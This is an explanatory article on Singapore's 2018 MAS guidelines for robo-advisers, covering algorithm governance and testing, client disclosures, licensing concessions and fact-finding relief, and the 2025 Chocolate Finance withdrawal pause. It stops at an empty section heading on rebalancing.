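# Singapore's 2018 Guidelines on Robo-Advisers (MAS Guidelines on Provision of Digital Advisory Services)

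## What a robo-adviser does and what Singapore's guidelines are

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued the Guidelines on Provision of Digital Advisory Services (CMG-G02) in October 2018. They set out what MAS expects of firms that give investment advice by algorithm, which it calls "digital advisers" but which are more commonly known as robo-advisers. The guidelines cover the algorithm and the people who design, test and oversee it, and explain which licences a firm needs. They also relax some licensing and fact-finding rules for firms that accept certain safeguards.

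Press coverage suggests that MAS released the guidelines on 9 October 2018. *MAS Issues Guidelines to Facilitate Provision of Digital Advisory Services* (Fintech News Singapore, 2018), a reprint of the regulator's announcement, carries that date. In *Singapore's Robo-Advisors Get Marching Orders*, Burroughes (2018) wrote on 10 October that MAS had published the guidelines "yesterday". Neither source entirely rules out 8 October.

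### One client's path through the service

A digital adviser is a firm that advises clients through a "client-facing tool", software that deals with the client directly, with little or no human involvement. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Provision of Digital Advisory Services* (2017), the consultation paper that preceded the guidelines, distinguishes these tools from software that helps a human professional serve clients.

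This example uses invented figures to show how a robo-adviser works. A client with S$10,000 to invest enters the amount and answers questions about how much risk she can tolerate, what she wants the money for and when she will need it. An algorithm scores her answers and assigns her a risk profile. The firm's method matches each profile to a mix of assets and uses that mix to recommend a portfolio. Hers might be 60% shares and 40% bonds, held through two exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds whose units trade on a stock exchange. Robo-advisers typically offer ETFs and seldom cover the full range of investment products that a conventional adviser might discuss.

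If she accepts, the firm relays her order to a broker, which buys S$6,000 of the share fund and S$4,000 of the bond fund. Some firms send clients to open their own accounts with a broker and never handle the cash. Others pool many clients' money or assets in a single "omnibus" account. This difference strongly affects which licence the firm needs.

Suppose the share fund then rises by 20% and the bond fund stays flat. She now holds S$7,200 in shares and S$4,000 in bonds, so shares have risen to about 64% of her S$11,200 portfolio. To bring shares back to 60%, the software sells S$480 of the share fund and puts the proceeds into the bond fund. This is called rebalancing, and the software does it periodically and automatically.

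Rebalancing restores the target allocation that the algorithm set when the client signed up. If she has since lost her job, rebalancing will keep restoring the same 60/40 split until someone asks about her circumstances again. SingaporeLegalAdvice's *Robo Advisors in Singapore*, a legal guide for the public, accordingly lists reassessing the client's risk profile over time among the steps robo-advisers should take.

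Robo-advisers appeal to investors mostly because they charge less. They keep fees down by employing fewer human advisers and usually following a passive strategy, which tracks markets instead of trying to beat them. SingaporeLegalAdvice puts typical robo-adviser fees at 0.2% to 0.8% of assets a year, against 1% to 2% for a traditional adviser. On S$10,000, that is S$20 to S$80 a year, compared with S$100 to S$200. But a few onboarding questions cannot capture complicated finances, and robo-advisers don't give detailed advice on insurance or property.

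Both start-ups and banks offer robo-advice in Singapore. StashAway and Syfe are dedicated platforms, while Endowus combines automated options with human advice. Singapore's big banks have offered robo-advice since 2018, according to Pereire and Lin (2026) in *Fintech 2026*, a practice guide for lawyers. DBS customers, for example, can hold an algorithm-managed portfolio called DigiPortfolio alongside an ordinary account.

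### Why a fault in the algorithm spreads

MAS's main worry about this model is that every client goes through the same algorithm, so a fault or bias in it "would adversely affect all the clients of the digital adviser", as MAS wrote in 2017. The final version is slightly softer. *MAS issues guidelines for providers of digital advisory services* (Hamblin, 2018) reports that the harm could reach a large number of clients or all of them.

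A coding error in a robo-adviser's questionnaire can give nearly every client a wrong score without giving them all the wrong portfolio. Suppose a developer enters the scores for one question backwards, so that the most cautious answer earns the points meant for the boldest. The firm sorts scores into a few risk profiles, so a client whose score is near the middle of a band may still land in the right one. Clients near a boundary get the wrong portfolio and keep it, because the website works and the trades go through, so nothing looks odd to them.

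A human adviser who misjudges a client harms that one client. Bad training or a skewed sales target can cause mistakes across a whole firm, but each adviser still has a chance to notice that the advice doesn't suit the client. For example, an adviser who meets a retired client with modest savings and a form full of high-risk answers can ask whether the client understood the questions. A client-facing tool has only the answers, and can follow up on them only in ways its designers anticipated.

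MAS also observed that clients who never meet an adviser may have no chance to ask about a recommendation they don't understand. Such questions can reveal mistakes in the advice, so the online process weakens one check on errors.

Robo-advice differs from the algorithmic tools that professionals use because it reaches the client without an intermediary. MAS therefore made the firm responsible for ensuring that its tool collects and analyses everything the law requires an adviser to consider, and made the board and senior management answerable for the algorithm. Because the software applies the same rules to every client, a fault can affect many of them, but it is also easier to find. A firm can test its software on thousands of hypothetical clients before serving real ones, which it cannot do with human advisers.

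In its announcement of the guidelines, reproduced in Finextra's *Singapore eases rules for robo-advisors*, MAS named cyber threats as a risk alongside faulty algorithms, since robo-advisers receive, store and send almost everything electronically. A service can also fail its clients when its advice is sound. In March 2025 Chocolate Finance, a Singapore firm that SingaporeLegalAdvice classes as a robo-adviser, paused "instant withdrawals" on its app after an unusual surge of requests. Customers faced a wait of 3 to 10 working days, and MAS followed up to make sure that the firm met redemptions in an orderly way. The problem affected many clients at once, but it was a shortage of ready cash, which better testing of an investment algorithm would not have prevented.

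### Two existing Acts and no new licence

Two statutes govern robo-advisers. The Securities and Futures Act (SFA) covers fund management and dealing in securities and other capital markets products, and the Financial Advisers Act (FAA) covers advice on investment products. A robo-adviser may fall under one or both, depending on what it does with clients' orders and money.

MAS wrote in its consultation paper that the licensing and conduct rules in the two Acts "can accommodate digital advisory services". It judged that only particular rules needed adjusting, so it did not design a separate regime for automated advice. Institutions already regulated under the SFA and FAA could offer robo-advice, and some had started, according to the regulator's June 2017 announcement in Mondo Visione's *Facilitating The Provision Of Digital Advisory Services* (2017). Australia had also fitted robo-advice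 into an existing licence and issued guidance in August 2016.

An adviser owes a client the same duty whether a person or a program composes the advice. Under section 27 of the Financial Advisers Act, an adviser must have a reasonable basis for recommending an investment product to anyone who may reasonably be expected to rely on the recommendation. The adviser must give due consideration to that person's investment objectives, financial situation and particular needs. A firm cannot defend a bad recommendation by showing that its algorithm worked as designed if the design ignored something the Act requires an adviser to consider.

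The old rules fit robo-advisers poorly in places because they were written with a different business in mind. MAS Notice FAA-N16 lists the information that an adviser must take reasonable steps to collect before making a recommendation, including employment status, regular income, existing investments and financial commitments. Going through that list is reasonable in a meeting but discouraging on a phone screen. Likewise, a new company that wants to manage ordinary investors' money will struggle to show the corporate track record that the SFA regime expects of fund managers.

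MAS kept the existing framework and loosened it in places. Hamblin presents the guidelines as applying existing rules to a new kind of firm, while Burroughes stresses the red tape that MAS was removing, and both descriptions are fair.

### What "guidelines" means in Singapore

MAS works with instruments of different legal force. Parliament passes Acts, such as the SFA and FAA. Subsidiary legislation made under an Act adds detail and is also law. A notice, such as FAA-N16, imposes binding requirements on a class of firms, and breaching one can be a criminal offence.

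Guidelines carry less force than any of these. Under MAS's classification, they set out principles or "best practice standards" for conduct. A firm that departs from them commits no criminal offence and incurs no civil penalty, although MAS encourages firms to observe their spirit. However, how well a firm follows guidelines may affect MAS's overall assessment of the risk it poses. The law firm Baker McKenzie makes the same point about other MAS guidelines in *Consequences of regulatory breach*. A poor assessment is serious for a company that needs an MAS licence to operate, even without a fine.

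A firm that launches its tool without testing it goes against the guidelines, but does not commit an offence on that ground alone. If the untested tool then recommends portfolios without a reasonable basis, the firm has broken the law by breaching section 27 of the FAA. In this respect, the guidelines describe how a careful firm complies with the Acts. They also give MAS specific things to ask about when it inspects a firm, before any client has lost money.

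Strictly, robo-advisers' legal obligations come from the statutes and notices underlying the guidelines, though commentators sometimes blur this distinction. SingaporeLegalAdvice, for example, writes that a robo-adviser "must satisfy" the guidelines' requirements on suitability, disclosure and algorithm governance. This is sound practical advice, since few licensed firms would choose to defy their regulator. But the penalty it lists for acting as a financial adviser without a licence, a fine of up to S$75,000, up to three years in prison, or both, comes from section 6 of the FAA and could not be created by a guideline.

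The licensing concessions work differently from the general expectations because a firm must meet MAS's stated conditions to get relief from particular rules. A start-up relying on a concession therefore has much less room to treat the guidelines as advisory than a bank that already complies with the ordinary rules.

### From consultation to final text

MAS published its consultation paper on 7 June 2017 and took comments until 7 July. It said it welcomed robo-advisers because they could improve consumers' access to low-cost investment advice, complementing existing channels. In Part A, MAS set out its expectations for the governance of algorithms and asked what minimum standard of care a digital adviser should exercise. In Part B, it proposed changes to the rules on the suitability of advice, portfolio management and the execution of trades. The Nation's *Path clear for robo advisers in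 financial services* emphasised Part B and described "major concessions" to the industry.

MAS issued the final guidelines about sixteen months after the consultation paper. According to the MAS release carried by Finextra, they incorporated feedback from the public consultation and lessons from MAS's dealings with the industry. MAS did not say in the release which comments led to which changes, but the final guidelines differ from the proposals on at least two points. In 2017 MAS had asked how much a firm should tell clients about its algorithm, and the 2018 guidelines set a minimum list. MAS had also proposed to excuse firms from full fact-finding case by case, but the final version offers an exemption on general conditions. Both changes made it easier for firms to know in advance what MAS would require of them, in line with its stated aim of clarifying how existing rules apply.

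Lee Boon Ngiap, then MAS's assistant managing director for capital markets, described the aim as supporting innovation "while maintaining adequate safeguards to protect investors' interests". These goals conflict less than they might seem to, because cheap advice benefits investors who would otherwise get none, provided that the advice is suitable. In making the concessions, MAS was betting that simple, diversified products and some well-chosen screening questions could make much of a long interview unnecessary.

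There is good evidence that the 2018 guidelines, written when robo-advice was still a novelty, remained in force in early 2026, and no sign of a substantial revision before then. SingaporeLegalAdvice's legal guide, updated on 27 February 2026, treats CMG-G02 as operative, reproduces its annex on licensing and mentions no amendment. It also confirms that Singapore still has no statute defining robo-advisers as a distinct category. Pereire and Lin likewise describe firms that advise on shares, bonds and funds as regulated under the FAA and SFA. In October 2026, after the legal guide was updated, MAS issued AI risk management guidelines for financial institutions generally, which take effect in October 2027.

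## Rules for designing, testing, overseeing and explaining the algorithm

A single fault in a client-facing tool can affect every client, so MAS's expectations apply well before the tool is in use. MAS first described them in its June 2017 consultation paper and kept many of them, some in changed form, in the October 2018 guidelines. Hamblin's account of the final version is a short news summary, so it may omit duties that the guidelines contain.

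### Designing the questions and the scoring

A digital adviser should make sure the method behind its algorithm is sound. The tool should collect all the information it needs and analyse it well enough to support a suitable recommendation. Hamblin lists these points among the final expectations. MAS prescribes no particular method, so each firm chooses its own questions, scores and portfolios and must be able to defend them.

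Clients often contradict themselves. Someone might say she is saving for a flat she hopes to buy next year, then choose an investment horizon of twenty years. In 2017, the Monetary Authority of Singapore suggested that the tool could ask more questions, or that the firm could contact the client. It mentioned pop-up boxes that alert clients to inconsistent answers, and software that flags those answers for staff to follow up. Pop-ups cost little, but a client in a hurry may change whichever answer clears the alert. Follow-up by staff is more reliable but brings back some of the labour cost that robo-advisers try to avoid. The 2018 guidelines kept the duty to spot and resolve contradictions.

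MAS wanted firms to use tools to screen out clients who are unsuitable even for "traditional" ETFs, meaning plain funds that use no borrowing and few derivatives. Its examples were clients who need to preserve their capital and clients who cannot afford to lose the sum they invest. Firms screen clients with knock-out questions, whose answers can end the process. Those screened out may need a human adviser instead.

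A hypothetical questionnaire has five questions, each worth one to five points. A total of 5 to 11 leads to a cautious portfolio, 12 to 18 to a balanced one and 19 to 25 to a growth portfolio made up mostly of shares. A client gives the boldest answer to the first four questions and earns 20 points. On the fifth, he says he cannot afford to lose his principal and earns one point. His total of 21 would put him in the growth portfolio.

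That would be a bad result, because his appetite for risk does not help him bear a loss. The fifth answer should override the total. The tool should first point out the contradiction, since he may have misread a question. If he confirms that he cannot afford the loss, it should recommend no portfolio and suggest that he speak to a human adviser. If he made a mistake, he can correct the answer and continue.

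### Testing before launch and after changes

Under MAS's 2018 guidelines, a firm back-tests its tool by feeding in hypothetical client answers and comparing the results with the firm's risk-profiling methodology. According to Hamblin, these tests should show that the algorithm scores clients correctly and consistently, and that it then produces the intended asset allocation and recommendation. Elsewhere in finance, back-testing usually means running an investment strategy on past market data to see how it would have performed.

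The difference has caused some confusion abroad. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *DA-2.2 Testing and Updating Algorithms* (2019) repeats the wording of MAS's 2017 proposal almost exactly, but defines back-testing as an estimate of how a strategy would have performed in the past. A portfolio could do well on that test even if a faulty questionnaire causes it to be recommended to clients it doesn't suit. MAS's version of the test would detect the faulty questionnaire but cannot show whether the portfolio is a good investment.

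Suppose the developer of the hypothetical questionnaire puts the knock-out check in the wrong place, so that it runs only for clients with cautious scores. A tester who tries the obvious case, a nervous client who cannot afford a loss, sees the tool reject that client and concludes that the check works. But the client with 21 points never reaches the check, and the tool recommends the growth portfolio.

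A thorough back-test would expose the error. Five questions with five possible answers each give 3,125 combinations, which a computer can run in moments. Of these, 625 include the knock-out answer, and under the firm's methodology none of them should lead to a recommendation. The faulty tool correctly makes no recommendation for 190 of them, but it recommends the balanced portfolio for 420 and the growth portfolio for 15. All 435 errors have totals of 12 or more, which narrows the developer's search for the fault.

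This testing works only if the methodology is right. If the firm had decided that affordability was just one score among five, the tool would have passed because it followed the methodology. Finding that kind of mistake takes someone who understands investment advice, so MAS expects firms to employ people with the expertise to develop and review the methodology.

In 2017 MAS also proposed that firms carry out a "gap analysis" before launch, comparing their systems with MAS's Notice and Guidelines on Technology Risk Management and dealing with any shortfalls. Chan, in *MAS Proposal on Robo-Advisers*, says the notice was last revised in March 2014 and the guidelines date from June 2013. The analysis addresses technology risks that a back-test would miss, such as leaks of client data. Hamblin does not mention a gap analysis in the final guidelines, but reports that the board must ensure that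 the firm follows both the technology guidelines and the notice, which is binding in any case.

MAS proposed that firms repeat both the back-tests and the gap analysis when they changed the tool. A Conventus Law commentary (2017) noted that the draft left unclear whether this meant every change or only important ones. Hamblin's summary of the final text mentions testing when a firm makes changes but gives no threshold. The ambiguity hardly matters for back-tests, which a firm can automate and rerun with little effort, but a full gap analysis after every minor correction would be much more of a burden.

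### Monitoring a tool that has clients

The 2017 paper listed three minimum processes for monitoring algorithms. Firms would need access controls to manage changes, a way to suspend advice if they detected an error or bias, and regular compliance checks on the quality of the advice.

Access controls stop a developer from altering a score without anyone else's approval. The final guidelines also include them. Hamblin reports that boards and senior managers must prevent unauthorised access and appoint people to approve changes.

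Suspending advice limits how many clients a fault can harm, but it does not help clients already in the wrong portfolio, and the software may keep rebalancing their holdings to the wrong mix. MAS's 2017 list did not include tracing or compensating those clients, although a firm that had advised them without a reasonable basis would still be accountable under the Financial Advisers Act.

As part of the compliance checks, a qualified human adviser was to review a sample of completed transactions against the Act's requirements. These reviews can catch problems that back-tests miss. For example, if most clients misunderstand a badly worded question, the tool will still score their answers as intended and pass every back-test, but an adviser who reads real cases may notice that unusually many retirees have asked for aggressive portfolios.

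MAS did not propose a sample size, though size strongly affects the chance of finding a fault. If a fault affects 1% of clients, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. The reviewer still has to recognise the problem. A firm could improve its chances by also reviewing cases with unusual combinations of answers.

Summaries of the final guidelines cover only part of this list. Hamblin mentions resources for monitoring the algorithms' performance, but not the power to suspend advice or the review of completed transactions. The final guidelines do require firms to tell clients when they may halt the service, which implies that they can. SingaporeLegalAdvice also says MAS expects human oversight and periodic review. MAS therefore probably kept the substance of the list, but neither summary shows whether it kept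 the detailed requirement for a qualified adviser to check samples.

### What the board must approve, and tools from vendors

The board and senior management are "ultimately responsible" for the client-facing tool (quoted in Hamblin). They must set up systems and processes to approve the tool's design and the development of its methodology, and to maintain it. They must also approve the policies and procedures that govern it.

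Most of this was already in the 2017 draft. Hamblin's account of the final version includes three points that the draft's list of board duties lacked:

- The firm must have enough resources to monitor how its algorithms perform.
- It must train everyone who uses the tool.
- It must keep documents that describe the design and development of the algorithms.

The documents may matter most in practice. Without a written methodology, a tester has no intended result to compare with the tool's output, and a new employee cannot tell a deliberate choice from a mistake. Documents also let an MAS inspector check what the board approved. Directors should understand the method well enough to question it, though they do not need to read code. In the hypothetical case above, a director could reasonably ask what happens to a client who wants high returns and cannot afford a loss.

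A firm that buys its tool from a vendor remains responsible for it. MAS explained in 2017 that a vendor does not need a licence if it does not advise clients directly and only supplies technology, such as a "white-label" platform that the adviser offers under its own brand. The adviser should carry out due diligence on the vendor and monitor how it develops and manages the algorithms. MAS's general Guidelines on Outsourcing also apply.

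Some of these duties are harder to meet if a vendor wants to keep its methods secret. A firm can back-test a tool without seeing its code, since it needs only clients' answers and the resulting recommendations. But its board cannot sensibly approve a methodology that the vendor refuses to explain. The firm would benefit from a contract that requires the vendor to explain its methodology and give advance notice of changes, because an update can invalidate earlier tests.

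### What clients must receive in writing

The minimum list of disclosures in the 2018 guidelines has three items. Firms must tell clients in writing about:

- the assumptions, limitations and risks of the algorithms;
- the circumstances in which the firm may override the algorithms or temporarily halt the service;
- any material adjustments to the algorithms.

Many portfolio methods, including MAS's example of Modern Portfolio Theory, estimate the balance between risk and return for different mixes of assets. These estimates often use past data, so a useful disclosure would warn that markets may behave differently in future. The point about overrides matters mainly in a crisis, since MAS had noted that some firms override the algorithm or stop the service in extreme market conditions. A client who expects an automatic service should know beforehand that people may step in.

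MAS's Notice on Information to Clients and Product Information Disclosure (FAA-N03), which is older than the Guidelines and binding, covers conflicts of interest. It requires advisers to disclose in writing any actual or potential conflict arising from a connection with a product provider. A robo-adviser's firm might build such a conflict into the algorithm by designing it to favour funds that pay the firm or its affiliates higher commissions, and the client would see only a recommendation that appears neutral.

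MAS also proposed in 2017 that firms explain why they recommend only selected products, and tell clients that investments the firm had not considered might be similar or better. Chan read this as a duty to reveal those other investments, but the proposal as worded would have required only a statement that they may exist. A general warning is easy to write but gives a client little information. A list of cheaper alternatives would be much more useful, though firms would be much less willing to provide one.

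According to SingaporeLegalAdvice, disclosures should be in plain English and easy to understand. Firms that do not assess a client's full finances must give a further warning. Hamblin says digital advisers may advertise their services but should not advertise the specific model portfolios they might recommend. This makes sense because a client who has already chosen a portfolio from an advertisement may answer the questionnaire with that result in mind.

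### Whether disclosure helps clients

Research on Singapore's investors gives some reason to doubt that many robo-advice clients use this information. Gordon Tan, a researcher at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, argues in *Robo-advisors and the financialization of lay investors* (2020) that robo-advisers make their clients passive, use opaque algorithms and may weaken efforts to improve financial literacy.

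In a commentary on that study, Tan attributes the passivity partly to the apparent objectivity of algorithms and partly to interfaces that discourage clients from taking more control. Clients can open an account in about 15 minutes, and the low effort is one of the main attractions. Reading a disclosure about an algorithm's assumptions takes the kind of effort these clients hope to avoid. Tan nevertheless praises StashAway's free courses and Syfe's workshops, and argues that firms should not treat such education as optional.

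Investors who make their own decisions seem more curious about where advice comes from. For *Summoning the digital investor*, Tan (2025) surveyed 1,000 people in Singapore, 360 of whom invested through fintech platforms, and held 18 follow-up interviews. Some interviewees distrusted investment ideas in their apps because they could not tell whether a professional or an AI had written them. Tan concludes that apps should be open about how reliable their sources are and how they compile the information.

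That study covered brokerage apps, where users pick their own investments, so its findings may not apply to people who have chosen to delegate those choices. Tan also cautions that the findings do not represent all investors. Neither study tested whether clients who read an algorithm disclosure make better decisions than those who do not.

Disclosure can be worthwhile even when few clients read it, because journalists and regulators can compare a firm's written statements with its conduct. A client in a dispute with a firm can also cite those statements in a complaint, including one to the Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre, which SingaporeLegalAdvice lists among the available remedies.

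### The Chocolate Finance suspension

The suspension of instant withdrawals at Chocolate Finance in March 2025 shows that a disclosed limit can still surprise customers. According to Fintech News Singapore (2025), customers were earning air miles by using the firm's debit card to pay bills through the AXS payment service. They did this so much that the firm found the rewards programme unsustainable and removed AXS payments on 5 March. It later admitted that it had communicated the change badly. Many customers feared that the firm was short of cash, and on 10 March it paused instant withdrawals after a surge of requests.

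Chocolate Finance appears to fall under the 2018 guidelines, which apply to digital advisers whichever licence they hold. In a statement that Mothership (2025) reproduced, MAS called it "an online robo advisory service" and said that its operator, Chocfin, held a capital markets services (CMS) licence for fund management. However, during the episode MAS emphasised Chocfin's duties as a licensed fund manager. The Edge Singapore quoted a spokesperson as saying that Chocfin had to keep customers' money separate and in independent custody, and explain when redemptions might not be instant.

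The problem was liquidity, and neither MAS nor the firm blamed a faulty algorithm. Selling fund investments and returning the proceeds normally takes several days, but Chocolate Finance had offered instant withdrawals of up to S$20,000 a day through what DealStreetAsia's *SG fintech Chocolate Finance halts instant withdrawals* calls its "Chocolate Liquidity Programme". The firm said the pause in instant withdrawals was "not a liquidity issue", according to Singapore Law Watch's *Eight complaints against finfluencers lodged with MAS in 2025* (2025), and attributed it to the volume of transactions. That is fair if it means that customers' investments were intact, but the firm had promised liquidity by offering instant access, and it stopped keeping that promise when too many people wanted their money at once.

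SingaporeLegalAdvice reports that the firm's terms apparently stated that it might pause instant withdrawals. The warning did not prevent the rush, and it may have given worried customers a reason to withdraw before a pause began. No published figures show how many of them had read it. The firm had also promoted instant withdrawals as a benefit, and customers were more likely to remember the benefit than the exception.

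MAS separately questioned Chocfin about how it had represented the instant withdrawals programme. In September 2025, MAS published guidelines on digital advertising by financial institutions, effective 25 March 2026. The Straits Times linked the guidelines to the Chocolate Finance episode.

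## Licensing exemptions and the conditions attached to them

During the Chocolate Finance episode, MAS dealt with the operator mainly as a fund manager because its licence covered fund management. Another robo-adviser with a nearly identical app might hold a different licence. The licence depends on whether the firm holds clients' money, what it invests in and how much it can trade without asking clients.

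### Which licence a firm needs

A firm that only gives advice needs a financial adviser's licence under the FAA. One that also manages portfolios or runs a trading platform generally needs a CMS licence under the SFA. A CMS licence holder does not need a financial adviser's licence to advise clients. It notifies MAS that it is acting as an "exempt financial adviser" and must still follow the FAA's conduct rules.

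The Monetary Authority of Singapore drew this up as a decision tree in Annex A of its 2017 consultation paper. Slightly condensed, it runs as follows:

1. Does the firm offer a platform for trading, beyond passing on orders that follow from its advice? If so, it needs a CMS licence for dealing.
2. Does it hold clients' money or run an omnibus account? If so, it needs a CMS licence for fund management.
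3. Does it have discretion over clients' portfolios, for example under a limited power of attorney? If not, a financial adviser's licence is enough and the firm can stop here.
4. Does that discretion go beyond restoring the allocation it originally recommended? If so, it needs a CMS licence for fund management.
5. Do the portfolios contain anything other than collective investment schemes (CIS), which are pooled funds such as unit trusts and ETFs? If so, it needs a CMS licence for fund management. If not, a financial adviser's licence is enough.

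SingaporeLegalAdvice, which reproduces the tree annexed to the final guidelines, describes the same limits on client money and discretion.

Three hypothetical firms illustrate the conditions. Alder recommends portfolios of ETFs, sends the orders to a broker where each client has an account, and rebalances the portfolios from time to time. It needs only a financial adviser's licence. Birch offers the same portfolios but pools its clients' holdings in an omnibus account, so it needs a CMS licence for fund management. Cedar works like Alder but puts 5% of each portfolio into the shares of individual companies, which is enough to require a CMS licence. Cedar could avoid this requirement by dropping the shares or by giving up automatic rebalancing.

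Clients can look up a firm's licence in MAS's Financial Institutions Directory. According to SingaporeLegalAdvice, customers of an unlicensed platform cannot use the Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre, and their only recourse may be a police report or the Small Claims Tribunal.

### New fund managers without a track record

Birch would have struggled to get its licence under the ordinary rules. In 2017, a company that wanted to manage retail investors' money normally needed five years' experience of doing so in a jurisdiction with comparable regulation. MAS also looked for at least S$1 billion in total assets under management. A start-up would need 100,000 clients investing S$10,000 each to reach that figure, and it could not serve any in Singapore without a licence.

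In an October 2018 announcement carried by Finextra, MAS made digital advisers without the corporate track record eligible if they met three other safeguards: directors and senior managers with experience in fund management and technology, portfolios containing only "non-complex" CIS, and an independent audit at the end of the first year. The announcement does not mention the S$1 billion requirement separately, but a waiver that left it in place would have helped very few start-ups.

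After the consultation, MAS changed the condition on portfolios more than any other condition, becoming stricter about direct holdings and more relaxed about the type of fund. It had proposed that at least 80% of a portfolio be in traditional ETFs, with the rest allowed in listed shares, listed investment-grade bonds and currency contracts used for hedging. Under the condition MAS announced, a portfolio can be made up entirely of plain unit trusts, but one with 85% in ETFs and 15% in listed shares would not qualify.

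A non-complex product can still be risky. A plain share fund, for example, can lose a large part of its value in a crash. Conversely, ASIFMA's *AAMG response to MAS consultation on enhancements to PHS requirements* (2025), a submission from a financial industry association, argues that a conventional fund that uses a few derivatives to cut costs may count as complex even though it is no riskier than a similar fund without them. The label does keep out products that clients would find hard to understand, which is useful when they have no adviser to ask.

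The limits on which products robo-advisers can offer may also change. MAS published its response to feedback on the complex products framework on 15 May 2026, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS responds to feedback on proposed enhancements to Product Highlights Sheet requirements* (2026). If MAS interprets the robo-adviser condition in line with that framework, reclassifying a fund would change what these firms can offer.

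In 2017, MAS wanted the first-year audit to cover money laundering and terrorism financing, the handling of client assets, technology risk and the suitability of advice. After a year, an auditor can examine what the firm did with real clients, which no test before launch can show. But the earliest clients invest before the audit. MAS's announcement also doesn't mention a repeat audit, even though a firm may later rewrite its algorithm.

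MAS has no corporate record to examine, so it relies heavily on the records of the people in charge, and it has since become more demanding about them. Waystone's *Key Changes to MAS Guidelines on Licensing and Conduct of Business* describes a revision of the general guidelines for fund managers, made after August 2024. Chief executives and directors need experience of managing portfolios in the relevant assets or markets, and work in marketing or advice is not enough on its own. MAS may disregard experience gained more than ten years ago. Where individuals own the company, MAS expects its chief executive and executive directors to hold more than half the voting rights between them, which may be awkward for founders who need a lot of outside capital.

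The five-year and S$1 billion thresholds probably still apply to conventional retail fund managers in 2026. Waystone lists no change to them, and neither does Linklaters' *Singapore MAS updates licensing and conduct of business guidelines*, which covers a different revision and describes the changes as few and generally minor. One of those changes affects how a firm calculates its assets for the S$1 billion threshold, because MAS now defines assets under management, and the definition includes money that a firm has passed to another manager under a subcontract.

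### Advice without a full picture of the client's finances

The fact-finding list in MAS Notice FAA-N16 has nine items, and robo-advisers' usual questions did not cover most of them. MAS proposed to let firms skip seven, including income, debts and other commitments, existing investments, and whether the sum to be invested is a substantial part of the client's assets. Firms would still have to ask about objectives and risk tolerance.

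MAS originally planned to grant this relief case by case, and only to tools that advised on traditional ETFs with no human involved in the advice, though staff could still answer customer service questions. An applicant would have to show that its knock-out questions worked and that it could catch inconsistent answers. It would also have to warn clients in a risk disclosure statement that the recommendation did not take into account their financial circumstances, their existing investments or whether they could afford the sum.

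MAS would also consider whether the firm's online process influenced the amount that a client invested. An app that sets its default at S$20,000 clearly influences the amount, but the condition is harder to apply to a calculator that tells a client she must invest S$800 a month to retire at 60. The calculator arguably influences the amount too, although many people would consider it the most helpful part of the service. MAS did not say in the consultation paper what would count as influence.

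MAS announced in 2018 that digital advisers, previously given relief case by case, "will be exempted" from collecting the full set of information, on condition that they reduce the risk of unsuitable recommendations. Its example was a questionnaire that screens out clearly unsuitable clients. Hamblin lists knock-out questions and the handling of contradictory answers among the duties of every digital adviser under the final guidelines. Neither account mentions the condition about influencing the amount or the restriction to fully automated tools, so it is unclear whether MAS kept them.

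Since 29 December 2025, MAS has required advisers to assess and record whether a client is vulnerable, according to Waystone's *WCS MAS Regulatory Updates for 2025* (2026). FAA-N16 now makes checks before a transaction legally binding, and advisers must keep records of them for five years. Some of the safeguards, such as call-backs to confirm that a client has understood, suit sales by human representatives better than sales through an app. Waystone's summary does not explain how they apply to robo-advisers. SingaporeLegalAdvice, updated two months after the change, still describes a robo-adviser's fact-finding duty in terms of objectives and risk tolerance, which suggests that the 2018 relief remains in force.

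### Whether such advice can be suitable

A client can answer every screening question honestly and still get bad advice. Suppose a man has S$10,000 in savings and owes S$10,000 on a credit card at 25% interest. He wants growth, has ten years to invest and believes he could bear a loss, so the tool recommends a balanced portfolio. Paying off the card would save him about S$2,500 in interest over the next year with no risk, which hardly any portfolio could be expected to match. A human adviser who went through the FAA-N16 list would find the debt.

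The UK's Financial Conduct Authority was stricter on this than MAS. It stressed that firms must not lower suitability standards when they automate advice, Conventus Law reported in October 2017. The same commentary still welcomed MAS's proposal for recognising that robo-advisers have a different business model.

MAS gave two main reasons for the relief. First, robo-advice clients tend to decide for themselves how much to invest, without a salesperson pressing them to commit more. Second, traditional ETFs are cheap and diversified, so the risk to clients who buy more than they can afford is "relatively contained".

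The argument about products is partly sound. A diversified fund protects a client from the collapse of a single company, and low fees leave him with more of the return, but neither helps much if the whole market falls just as he loses his job and has to sell. The argument about choice is weaker, because a client can freely choose to invest more than he can afford. Those who made this argument to MAS also wanted to offer robo-advice and had an interest in shorter questionnaires.

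A better defence of the relief is that many of these clients would otherwise get no advice. The indebted man could buy the same ETFs through a broker without anyone asking about his goals, and the robo-adviser at least steers him towards a diversified mix. The relief is therefore reasonable for modest sums but much harder to justify for someone investing most of his life savings, and the tool may lack the information to distinguish the two cases.

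Firms could close much of this gap by asking two more questions, one about expensive debts and one about whether the investment exceeds half the client's savings. These would take less than a minute, and the relief allows firms to ask them. Banks have even less excuse for not knowing. Pereire and Lin note that customers of the banks' robo-advice services can invest straight from their deposit accounts, so the bank can already see part of their finances.

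The relief also leaves section 27 of the FAA in place, including the duty to consider the client's financial situation. If a client contests a recommendation, the firm may have to explain how it considered that situation with so little information.

### Passing orders to a broker

When Alder sends a client's order to a broker, it is "dealing" under the SFA, which normally requires a CMS licence. Financial advisers already had an exemption, but it covered only unlisted funds. It was of little use to robo-advisers because they usually offer ETFs, which are listed. In June 2015, MAS consulted on adding listed funds to the exemption, and in 2017 it proposed including other securities, such as shares and bonds.

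The amending regulations (Singapore Statutes Online, 2018) allow an adviser to pass on orders for any "specified product" except over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts traded privately instead of on an exchange. In 2017 MAS had described an order as incidental to advice if the client accepted a recommendation and traded in line with it. Under the regulations, the adviser must provide the customer with an advisory service, but the exemption applies "whether or not the customer relies on the advice".

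Before passing on an order, the adviser must disclose the product's risks in writing, get the client's written acknowledgement and keep a record of it. When a client opens an account, the adviser must also warn them that overseas-listed products may offer a different level of protection. This warning matters for robo-advisers because many ETFs trade on foreign exchanges.

Other conditions limit how the firm handles clients' money. Under the regulations, a licensed adviser that receives money for an investment must hand it over by the next business day, unless the client has agreed in writing to a later date. The money must go to the fund's manager or trustee, to someone they have authorised, or to a custodian that the client has authorised. The adviser may not accept cash or cheques made out to itself, except as payment for its own services. SingaporeLegalAdvice describes the restriction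 slightly more strictly, writing that robo-advisers operating as financial advisers may not handle clients' money at all.

### Rebalancing without asking each time

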